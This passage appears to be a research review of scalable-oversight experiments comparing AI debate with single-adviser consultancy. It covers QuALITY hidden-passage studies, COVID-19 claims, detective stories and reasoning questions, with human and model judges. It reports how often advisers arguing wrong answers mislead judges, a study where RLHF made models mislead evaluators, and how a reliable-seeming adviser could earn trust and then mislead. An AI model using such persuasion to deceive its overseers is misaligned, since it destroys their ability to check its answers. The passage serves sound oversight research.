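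Evaluators also gave wrong answers 100% confidence more often after the training. They earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one whatever confidence they stated, so they lost no money by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these figures as probabilities. But the payment was the same before and after training, so the increase probably means the arguments had become more convincing.

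### Did ordinary training cause the change?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the model received only the opening of each story during training. It estimated that 86% to 88% of these openings lacked the information needed to answer the question. The programs that scored the model's arguments received none of the story. Training could therefore teach the model to argue more convincingly, but not to answer correctly.

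They then repeated the version that imitated chatbot users, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both the model and the scoring program the full text. Training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they again cut the stories short for the model and withheld them from the scoring program, Llama 3.1's accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. They didn't retest the other version or repeat the part with human evaluators.

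In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team defended the set-up as realistic. They withheld the story from one scoring program on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they said that cutting long texts short is common in training. But their paper didn't mention either choice and presented the training as standard practice. The critique leaves little reason to think that ordinary training would have an effect this large.

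The human verdicts are still a valid measure of the evaluators' performance. The evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, even though they had the full text in front of them. If the model also lacked most of the story when it wrote the arguments they saw, they had access to more of the text than their adviser did, the reverse of the usual setup.

### Why the results differ from those with hidden passages

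The results differ partly because the studies compared debate with different baselines. The early studies compared it with quotes that writers had chosen for both sides, which already gave judges much of what a debate provides. The later experiments compared it with consultancy, in which one adviser picks all the evidence. Debate may help mainly by bringing out both sides' evidence, in which case the two sets of results don't conflict. In the single-turn study, quotes raised accuracy but arguments didn't, and most judges surveyed in the 2024 experiment said they relied mainly on quotes.

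Judges of hidden-passage debates were right 84% to 88% of the time, while judges who had 90 seconds with the story, the quotes and the arguments were right about 70% of the time. Seeing the text should not make people worse at answering questions about it. The hidden-passage debates came later, and the teams running them removed more of the doubtful questions and used either competitive debaters or a model that wrote longer arguments. These differences may explain much of the gap.

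Some judges who could skim the story ignored the advisers, but arguments can clearly still influence people who have access to the text. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had the story and were still much easier to mislead once the arguments improved. In the single-turn study, judges were more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more quotes.

Letting judges see the text briefly may leave an adviser with less to add. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, one participant answered 89% of QuALITY questions correctly with five minutes per question and no help. The team excluded this person because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. The other four averaged 49% on questions with four options, and improved substantially when they could question a chatbot. The chatbot made mistakes but wasn't trying to defend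 a wrong answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that access to the source text also helped a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, find errors in a set of 400 answers. Under a lenient rule for what counted as a catch, the model caught 173 errors with the text that it had missed without it, and missed only 25 that it had caught without it.

A lack of rebuttal is a weaker explanation. One round of replies made no difference in the two-turn study, and a fixed three rounds were enough for debate to beat consultancy in 2024. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, model judges that could not see the story were as accurate after one turn as after two. Rebuttal may still matter in some cases. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of mistaken verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides,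 before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

The judges' inability to ask questions explains even less, since Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

The existing data can't separate the effect of hiding the story from the effects of the baseline, the choice of questions and the advisers' skill. A direct test would give two groups of judges the same arguments and quotes but let only one group open the story. Some judges in each group would see the quotes without the arguments. The two-turn pilot came close to this test, because judges answered first without the story and then with it. Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose their judges and set the time limit.

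## Do the findings hold for other stories, contested claims and repeated advice?

Almost all the results so far come from questions about QuALITY stories, on which judges start with no real opinion. Four recent studies with human judges show whether similar results appear with detective stories, claims about COVID-19 and climate change, little-known scientific developments, and reasoning questions on which people consulted the same adviser several times.

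### Detective stories

The debates most like those about QuALITY stories come from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested Claude's persuasiveness in 2025.) Language models debated four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The 369 judges, recruited online, never saw the stories. Each read one six-turn debate without being able to ask questions, then chose a side and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

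Judges had instructions to pick the side accusing the real culprit, so they knew the other side was wrong. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus. Before the main debate, judges learned the answer to a short practice debate, but they got no feedback on the main one.

Judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the hidden-passage debates of 2023 and 2024, judges were right 84% and 88% of the time. In most of the new debates the team had slanted one side's rhetoric, which moved verdicts about nine percentage points towards that side whether or not it was accusing the culprit. But the 72 judges who read a debate without any slant were also right only 51% of the time.

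Accuracy did not rise with confidence. The 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. The margin of error for a group that size is about nine percentage points, so they may have been as accurate as everyone else, but they can't have been much more accurate.

Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 63% and 41% as a preference for whichever side speaks first. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so any difference in difficulty between the two pairs would look like an effect of order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Even if order had no effect, a random choice of two stories out of four would pick the two easiest one time in six. A proper test would present every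 story in both orders.

The choice of stories may also explain why accuracy was so low. Every untimed reader had correctly answered the QuALITY questions used in 2023 and 2024, whereas a detective puzzle is meant to fool people who have read all of it. For the innocent suspect, the team also chose the one whom readers of a mystery website had voted most likely to be guilty. A judge could therefore see all the important evidence, fairly presented, and still accuse the wrong person.

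In a story about a missing diamond necklace, for instance, the important clue was a set of heel marks. Of the 34 judges who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and many of that group suspected a colonel whose suit pockets were large enough to hide the necklace. These judges had failed to solve a puzzle, which is different from failing to notice that an adviser was hiding something.

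The judges were also less prepared, with a few minutes of practice, while the 2024 judges had two weeks of training and selection. The debaters had instructions to stick to the facts of the story, but the judges had no verified quotes to rely on. The length of the debates is unlikely to matter much, since they ran to roughly 600 to 800 words, not far below the 900-word maximum in 2024.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

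People who already hold an opinion may respond to advisers differently from people who have none. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy on true-or-false claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical views. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions.

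This study had no hidden passage. The advisers could cite reference sources, and the judges could draw on what they already knew about the pandemic. In consultancy, the adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, as in the earlier experiments. The procedure Rahman and colleagues describe ends with the judge's final verdict and written justification, and includes no feedback.

Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. That small change conceals two large effects in opposite directions. The team reports accuracy separately for consultants who argued for and against each judge's initial verdict, and adding up those sessions gives the judges' error rates with correct and incorrect consultants:

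| Share of verdicts that were wrong | All judges | Mainstream views | Sceptical views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an incorrect consultant | 39% | 36% | 42% |
| After an incorrect consultant | 63% | 71% | 53% |
| Before a correct consultant | 38% | 37% | 39% |
| After a correct consultant | 16% | 14% | 18% |

The deception rate was 63%, compared with 33% to 40% for the human consultants in 2023 and the GPT-4-Turbo consultants in 2024. The 2024 judges apparently did no worse with an incorrect consultant than people who heard no arguments. In the COVID-19 study, judges did much worse after talking to an incorrect consultant than they had alone a few minutes earlier. When judges agreed with the consultant, they were right only 56% of the time.

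The consultants' sources may be part of the reason. A consultant arguing for a false claim about masks can cite real scientific literature, and a judge may take the citation as proof without being able to tell whether the cited work supports the claim. Judges in 2024 had also had much more training. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4-Turbo, but this team did not have it write 16 drafts and pick the most persuasive one, so the consultants probably weren't unusually skilled.

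Judges with mainstream views were the easiest to mislead. Consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%, but raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 59% to 64%. After debate, mainstream judges were 71% accurate and sceptical judges 69%. Debate therefore beat consultancy by about 15 points among mainstream judges but only about 5 points among sceptical judges, and the 5-point lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

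The evidence for this contrast is weak. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups gave p = 0.13, and each group had only 34 people. Mainstream judges might trust citations to scientific papers more readily, but the study did not test this.

Much of debate's advantage came from helping judges who started with the right answer to keep it. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. In a debate, when one adviser argued against a judge's original answer, the other gave the judge a reason to keep it.

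Debate judges' stated confidence was also more accurate, with a final Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 in consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an overseer would have done better to give every claim a 50% chance than to rely on the consultancy judges' stated confidence.

Greater accuracy explains only part of the difference in Brier scores. Judges who were right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.210, and judges who did the same at 60% would have scored 0.240. That gap is 0.03, but the actual gap was 0.10. The other 0.07 must come from how judges used the confidence scale. Judges were overconfident in both formats, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence.

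These scores may make the judges' beliefs look slightly less accurate than they were. With only two answers, a judge should give the chosen one at least a 50% chance, but some judges gave initial ratings below 40. They were probably describing how sure they felt rather than stating a probability. This applies to both formats, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

The team also measured how far each judge's confidence moved towards the right answer. In debate, it moved about 15 points towards the right answer for both mainstream and sceptical judges. In consultancy, it moved about 13 points away from the right answer for mainstream judges and about 7 points towards it for sceptical judges, though the change for sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

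The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports an accuracy advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so the 10-point lead on COVID-19 is at the top of the range.

### Little-known science

Opinions about COVID-19 are often tied to politics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and are more likely to be simply mistaken about. For instance, a person who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably accept a false statement about American policy towards supersonic flight in the 1970s. The team arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

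Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words. As in the COVID-19 study, there was no hidden passage, and the advisers' advantage came from knowing more and arguing better. In consultancy, judges received the rules of the task and questioned the consultant to try to get the right answer. Each person judged only one session, so feedback could not have helped them in a later one.

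Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but showed no real change in consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct false beliefs and consultancy does not.

The rise in accuracy after debate is encouraging, but judges had started well below 50%. If they had all ignored their beliefs and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen by about nine points, more than half of the improvement. The percentages fit a sample of 92 debate judges, of whom 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it. For a sample of that size, the 95% range for final accuracy is about 47% to 68%. Debate probably made people doubt false beliefs, but it isn't clear that they ended up much more accurate than guessers.

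The comparison with consultancy is uncertain for the same reason. The consultancy percentages are consistent with a group of 80 judges, and a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of 92 and 80 could easily be due to chance. Debate judges also had more room to improve because they started ten points lower.

In another experiment, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The team says the benefit carries over to related questions, but with a p-value of 1.0, this result is not good evidence for that. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting produced a larger rise, from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028).

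Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often than less confident ones. This fits the results of the 2024 debates but conflicts with those from the detective stories. Judges who were less sure before the debate gained more from it.

### Repeated advice from the same adviser

People who use a chatbot every day can learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do so. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

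No information needed for the questions was hidden from participants, so they could in principle work out each answer themselves, but on average they got only about half right. The instructions warned them that the adviser "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically, but did not say that the adviser would be defending an assigned answer. The judges in New York had a much stronger reason for suspicion, because they knew that a consultant might be trying to mislead them.

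The clearest evidence about feedback comes from the third experiment, with 420 students. Some discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, while others saw only a one-line hint. In the first four sessions, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. A random half of the participants learned the right answer after each session. On the fifth question the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers chose a question that the participant had originally got right with high confidence. These are the shares of participants in the conversation groups who accepted the wrong answer:

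| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Participants who had received four wrong answers in a row were still talked out of a right answer about half the time.

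Participants who received feedback learned which advisers to trust, but this protected them only from the adviser with a bad record. When their adviser had been right four times, they accepted a wrong answer on the fifth question 67% of the time, much more often than participants who had received no feedback. They had learned that the adviser was reliable but couldn't tell when it was wrong. An AI system that told the truth whenever people could check its answers could build the same trust and then mislead them on questions they couldn't check.

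A consultancy experiment randomly assigns the adviser's side in each session, so earlier sessions give the judge no clue about the adviser's side in the next. Feedback can help a judge only by showing which tactics expose a false argument or how often the judge's own confidence is misplaced. The experiment by Jones and colleagues therefore can't show how much feedback helped the New York judges, or how much it would have helped the judges of 2024, who got none after training.

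Their first experiment, in which all participants received feedback, offers a closer comparison. Some participants had an adviser that was right in two of the first four sessions. On the last question, where they had been least sure of their original answer, the adviser persuaded them 71% of the time when it argued for a false answer. Only 21 people were in that position, so the true figure could be from about 50% to 90%. In the second experiment, which used the same design without feedback, an adviser with the same record persuaded participants 88% of the time on true and false answers combined.

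Much of the persuasion came from the arguments themselves. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants on the final question, while one-line hints that only stated the adviser's answer persuaded 17%. A conversation lets people question a wrong answer, but it also lets the adviser explain away their doubts.

### Does it help an adviser to be right?

An overseer can rely on consultancy only if correct advisers persuade people more often than incorrect ones do. Jones and colleagues expected such an advantage, but in their first experiment, GPT-4.5 won on the final question 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An overseer therefore could not tell from a participant's agreement with the adviser whether the answer was right.

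When the team combined suitable sessions from all four experiments, the language models were modestly more persuasive when they were right, convincing people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time. Nearly all the advantage came from people who started out confident. The statistical model predicts a difference of about 1 percentage point for someone who was initially 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Confident people whose original answer was right were harder to talk out of it, presumably because some of them knew enough to find the flaw in a false argument.

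The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the final question, where everyone initially disagreed with the adviser, GPT-5 persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false ones 63% of the time. Human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and false ones 33% of the time. They were less persuasive overall, but their success depended much more on whether the answer was true.

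These figures can be set beside those for consultants in the other experiments. The last column shows how much a judge's agreement multiplies the odds that the adviser is right:

| Adviser | People accept a true answer | People accept a false answer | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultants, hidden passage, 2023 | 88% | 40% | × 2.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden passage, 2024 | 89–94% | 33–38% | × 2.5–2.7 |
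| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims, 2025 | 84% | 63% | × 1.3 |
| GPT-5, reasoning questions, 2026 | 78% | 63% | × 1.2 |
| Human advisers, reasoning questions, 2026 | 65% | 33% | × 2.0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the figures for the reasoning questions cover only people who initially disagreed with the adviser, and the people advised by GPT-5 or a human had received feedback on earlier questions. Even so, the low figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are a reason not to apply the deception rates from hidden-passage experiments to other kinds of questions.

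On the reasoning questions, people with weak opinions were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. Judges in the hidden-passage experiments also started with almost no opinion, yet they were much more likely to believe a correct consultant than an incorrect one. Verified quotes are a likely reason, because an adviser who is right can usually find better ones. Being warned that the consultant might be arguing for the wrong answer probably helped too. Nobody has yet varied the quotes or the warning separately to test this.

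Better reasoning by the advisers may also matter. A model that knows physics can construct a plausible explanation for a wrong answer about physics, and people who don't know the subject have no text to check it against. Human advisers often lacked the knowledge to construct such explanations. Some even defended correct answers with false claims, such as that helium makes a balloon defy gravity.

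### Where the studies agree and clash on confidence

A single adviser can make people much more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment with GPT-4.5, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues treat 0% on this scale as a pure guess, so 76% corresponds to an 88% chance of being right. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after consultancy became 20 points more confident, compared with 10 points in debate. In 2024, consultancy judges were nearly as confident as debate judges but made almost twice as many mistakes.

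The studies also agree that people who start out unsure are easier to persuade, whether the advice is good or bad. When judges of COVID-19 claims were initially right but not very confident, they switched to the wrong answer 41% of the time in consultancy and 12% of the time in debate. For judges who were initially right and highly confident, the figures were 27% and 13%. An opponent seems to reduce the risk that bad advice will mislead an unsure judge. The scientific debates also helped the least confident judges most.

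Confident verdicts were more likely to be right in the 2024 debates and the science debates, but not in the debates about detective stories. The type of confidence scale is a weak explanation for this difference, because even a rough rating from 1 to 7 should tend to be higher for right verdicts if judges can tell them from wrong ones.

Low accuracy is only a partial explanation. Judges who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones have little to base their confidence on, and accuracy on the detective stories was close to 50%. But judges of the science debates were right only 58% of the time, and their confidence was still informative. They may have known something relevant about the subject, while the judges of the detective stories could use only what the debaters told them. That can't be the whole reason either, because the 2024 judges knew nothing about their stories, though they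 did have verified quotes.

The mix of detective stories may matter more. Judges were mostly right about one story and mostly wrong about another. If the misleading story felt just as convincing, judges would have made many confident mistakes on it, and pooling all four stories would hide any tendency for confident judges to do better within the easier ones. Liu and colleagues have released their participants' responses, so other researchers can check whether more confident judges were right more often within each story.

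## Language models as judges

Human judging is slow and hard to repeat. The human part of the 2024 experiment took more than a thousand hours of judging. Because people remember what they have read, Khan and colleagues could use each story in only one human experiment, which left them 200 questions in all. A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so researchers can give it the same question hundreds of times and change only the adviser, the word limit or the number of rounds. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran a small version of the 2024 model experiment in four hours for about $60.

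Whether such results apply to people depends on the question. Researchers can find out which of two formats works better using any model that ranks them as people would. But to estimate how often an incorrect consultant would deceive a person, they need a model that has as little information about the story as a person does and is misled by the same arguments about as often.

### GPT-4-Turbo as the judge

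Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, with the same kind of adviser their human judges had. The adviser was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which used the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The judge was right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy, 48% with no adviser and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore gave the judge more than 60% of the accuracy gain that came from reading the story, and consultancy less than 15%.

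Human judges were more accurate than the model in both formats, scoring 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy. The gap was twice as large in consultancy because the model accepted almost every consultant's answer. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

These two figures allow an estimate of the deception rate. If the judge accepts right answers at rate *c* and wrong ones at rate *d*, the deception rate is *d* and accuracy is ½ + (*c* − *d*)/2. At 54% accuracy, *c* is therefore 8 points higher than *d*. If their average is at least 90%, *c* is at least 94% and *d* at least 86%. Similar consultants deceived people only 33% to 38% of the time, so a researcher who used the model's deception rate to estimate the rate for people would have got more than double the true figure.

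Fleming's replication used GPT-4-Turbo advisers that wrote a single draft. On 40 questions, the judge believed 39 of the 40 consultants arguing for the correct answer and 27 of the 40 arguing for an incorrect one, a deception rate of 68% (margin of error about 15 points). The judge was right in 33 of 40 debates. The write-up reports average consultancy accuracy as 57.5%, but its counts (52 right out of 80) give 65%.

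### Persuasive consultants and persuasive debaters

When Khan and colleagues raised the number of drafts, incorrect consultants became more persuasive by a larger margin than correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The team attributes this to companies having already trained these models to argue well for right answers, which left more room to improve the arguments for wrong ones by choosing among drafts. Fleming's counts fit this explanation, since a correct consultant who already convinces the judge 39 times out of 40 can hardly improve.

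Part of the decline follows from how the team measured persuasiveness. A consultant's win rate *w* is the share of sessions in which the judge accepts its answer, so *w* = (*c* + *d*)/2, where *c* and *d* are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. When *w* is above 50%, accuracy can be at most 1.5 − *w*, so a win rate of 90% limits accuracy to 60%. A more sceptical judge that took into account that half the consultants were wrong might not have shown the same decline.

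Debate has no such ceiling, because one of the two debaters always loses. To compare debaters, the team held a tournament between 20 versions of four models and gave each an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Each debater also had one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap tended to grow with the debater's overall skill. When two copies of the same model debate, their overall skill is equal, so the judge's accuracy depends on this gap. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. On a separate set of questions, accuracy rose with the debaters' overall rating for each of three judge models.

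### Quotes, arguments and extra rounds

Khan and colleagues also tested what the judge relied on by letting advisers use only quotes, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because an adviser with a wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes reduced accuracy, much as it had for the people in the 2022 single-turn study who could skim the story.

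The team kept the arguments in its main experiment because people find them more natural to read. An overseer might get better verdicts by asking advisers only for evidence, but some answers are hard to prove that way. The team found that in 26% of the human judges' mistakes in debate, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

In debates of up to six rounds, the model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after that, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, as incorrect consultants became less persuasive. But correct consultants also became less persuasive, which suggests that the extra questions made the judge less inclined to agree with any consultant.

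### Overconfidence

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts that their human judges had read. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answers "A" and "B". The model was overconfident in every format, whereas people were underconfident in debate. A researcher who used the model to predict people's calibration in debate would therefore have wrongly expected them to be overconfident.

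Rescaling could correct some of this overconfidence. If a model says 95% when it is right 75% of the time, a researcher can read its 95% as 75%. But rescaling doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, and in consultancy that ranking was poor. Even the model's most confident verdicts were not highly accurate. When the team swapped the order of the two answers, the model also sometimes changed which one it judged correct, and was more than 98% confident both times.

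The model ranked the formats as people had, with higher selective accuracy for debate than for consultancy at every share of verdicts kept. Model judges may therefore be good enough for choosing between formats, but a confidence threshold for human verdicts has to come from tests with people.

### Other hidden passages, and consultants that choose a side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the results extend beyond science-fiction stories. The hidden passages were QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles with yes-or-no questions, and experts' explanations of the answers to the difficult science questions in GPQA. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

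Debate beat consultancy on these tasks. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than with no adviser. All the judges did best when they could read the passage. On five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate also beat consultancy, but it gave most of the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Choosing the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive without making the judge clearly more accurate. Using stronger models as debaters modestly raised accuracy on the hidden-passage tasks.

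Kenton and colleagues also studied "open" consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it considers right. For this, they reused the existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. On the hidden-passage tasks, Gemini's direct answer was right 88% of the time.

Judges were very accurate when the consultant had chosen the right answer and very inaccurate when it had chosen the wrong one. The team concludes that judges were about equally convinced either way. Judges were even easier to mislead when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the team had assigned it, probably because the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong were harder than average.

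In the equivalent debates, an opponent argued against the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen. Judges then caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones. On the hidden-passage tasks, this lowered their overall accuracy. If *c* is accuracy when the choice is right and *i* is accuracy when it is wrong, overall accuracy is

0.88*c* + 0.12*i*.

Each point of accuracy lost on right choices therefore cancels a gain of more than seven points on wrong ones. A judge that agreed with everything would be right 88% of the time and would never catch a mistake. If developers trained the consultant on that judge's verdicts, they would reward every error the consultant made. Kenton and colleagues therefore give more weight to how often judges notice a wrong answer, and debate did much better on that measure.

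### Training advisers to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested the effect of training debaters in 2024, using a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates by people and GPT-4 models, then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence at the end. Training made the model more likely to write the kind of speech that scored higher, without needing an answer key.

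The team also fine-tuned the judge, because an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Training on the human verdicts from the New York and 2024 experiments made it more accurate, better calibrated and less inclined to agree with consultants.

After debate training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions (p < 0.000001). Consultancy training made the consultant more persuasive, raising its win rate from 36% to 50%, but didn't noticeably change the judge's accuracy. That average was about 68%. If it stayed constant, the judge accepted about 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones before the training, and 68% and 32% after it. The deception rate would then have nearly doubled while overall accuracy stayed the same:

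| Judge and consultant | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts | 89–94% | 33–38% | 2.5–2.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo with one draft | 98% | 68% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts | at least 94% | at least 86% | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 before self-play | 54% | 18% | 3.0 |
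| Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 after self-play | 68% | 32% | 2.1 |

The fine-tuned judge comes much closer to people than the ordinary one. But its consultants were also far weaker models, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from the judge.

Debaters learned in training to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants learned to quote 70% less, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The team also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4o and the trained judge preferred almost exactly the same debaters (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge that had scored them.

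In the same experiment, the judge's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training, was 68% with one consultant. It rose to 72% when the judge assessed two consultants separately, one for each answer, and the program averaged the judge's probabilities. It was 75% when the judge read both consultants together, and 77% in debate, where the two sides could also respond to each other. Most of debate's nine-point gain therefore came from hearing a case for both answers, and at most two points came from rebuttal.

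### Newer judges

By 2026, researchers were testing much stronger models, but mostly on tasks without a hidden passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, a critic then decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The team scored judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything.

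Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. In one of these three pairs, a simpler prompt reduced the gain from 14 points to 7. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

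Their explanation would also account for the better results with hidden passages, where an adviser who has read the story always knows something the judge doesn't, and the quote software does part of the checking.

Carro and colleagues (2026) gave models the same debates about little-known science that had helped people correct false beliefs. Before any debate, the five large commercial models they tested were right 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 41% for people, so these models had fewer errors to correct. The paper's title says that weaker models do not correct themselves as people did. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, the only statistically significant change. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and the other three models' changed little. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84% to 77% (p = 0.041), so a single adviser could mislead a judge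 that was usually right without help.

To imitate people with false beliefs, the team instructed models to hold such beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. Because a model that keeps its false belief may just be following instructions, the comparison is weak evidence that models are worse than people at changing their minds. It does show that results vary widely between models.

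Pooling verdicts improved accuracy less for language models than for people. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they enlarged panels from three models to seven. In 2024, a majority vote over repeated GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy in debate by 4 points and slightly lowered it in consultancy, whereas pooling human verdicts added up to 10 points in every format. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes from one verdict to the next, so voting cannot remove them.

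### Has the judge already read the story?

A language model judge may have seen the hidden passage in training. The QuALITY stories are free on Project Gutenberg, and the questions and answers have been public since 2021. A judge that had memorized them would be harder to deceive than a person, so the measured deception rate would be too low.

To check whether a model judge has already learned the answers, researchers usually ask it the questions with no adviser. GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time in Khan and colleagues' experiment and on 16 of 40 questions in Fleming's, so it evidently couldn't recall the answers from the questions alone. A quote in a transcript might still help a model recall the story. A stricter check would test whether the judge's accuracy rose when it was shown a few quotes with no bearing on the answer. Researchers also have to repeat the check for each new model,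 since a later one may have learned what GPT-4-Turbo had not. The risk is greater with the Wikipedia questions, since models have probably already learned many of the facts, as Kenton and colleagues note.

Fine-tuning a judge on old transcripts can also expose it to the hidden stories. The self-play team removed test questions about any story covered in the training transcripts. Companies rarely disclose a model's original training data in full, so the safest way to avoid overlap with that data is to use stories written after the model's training ended.
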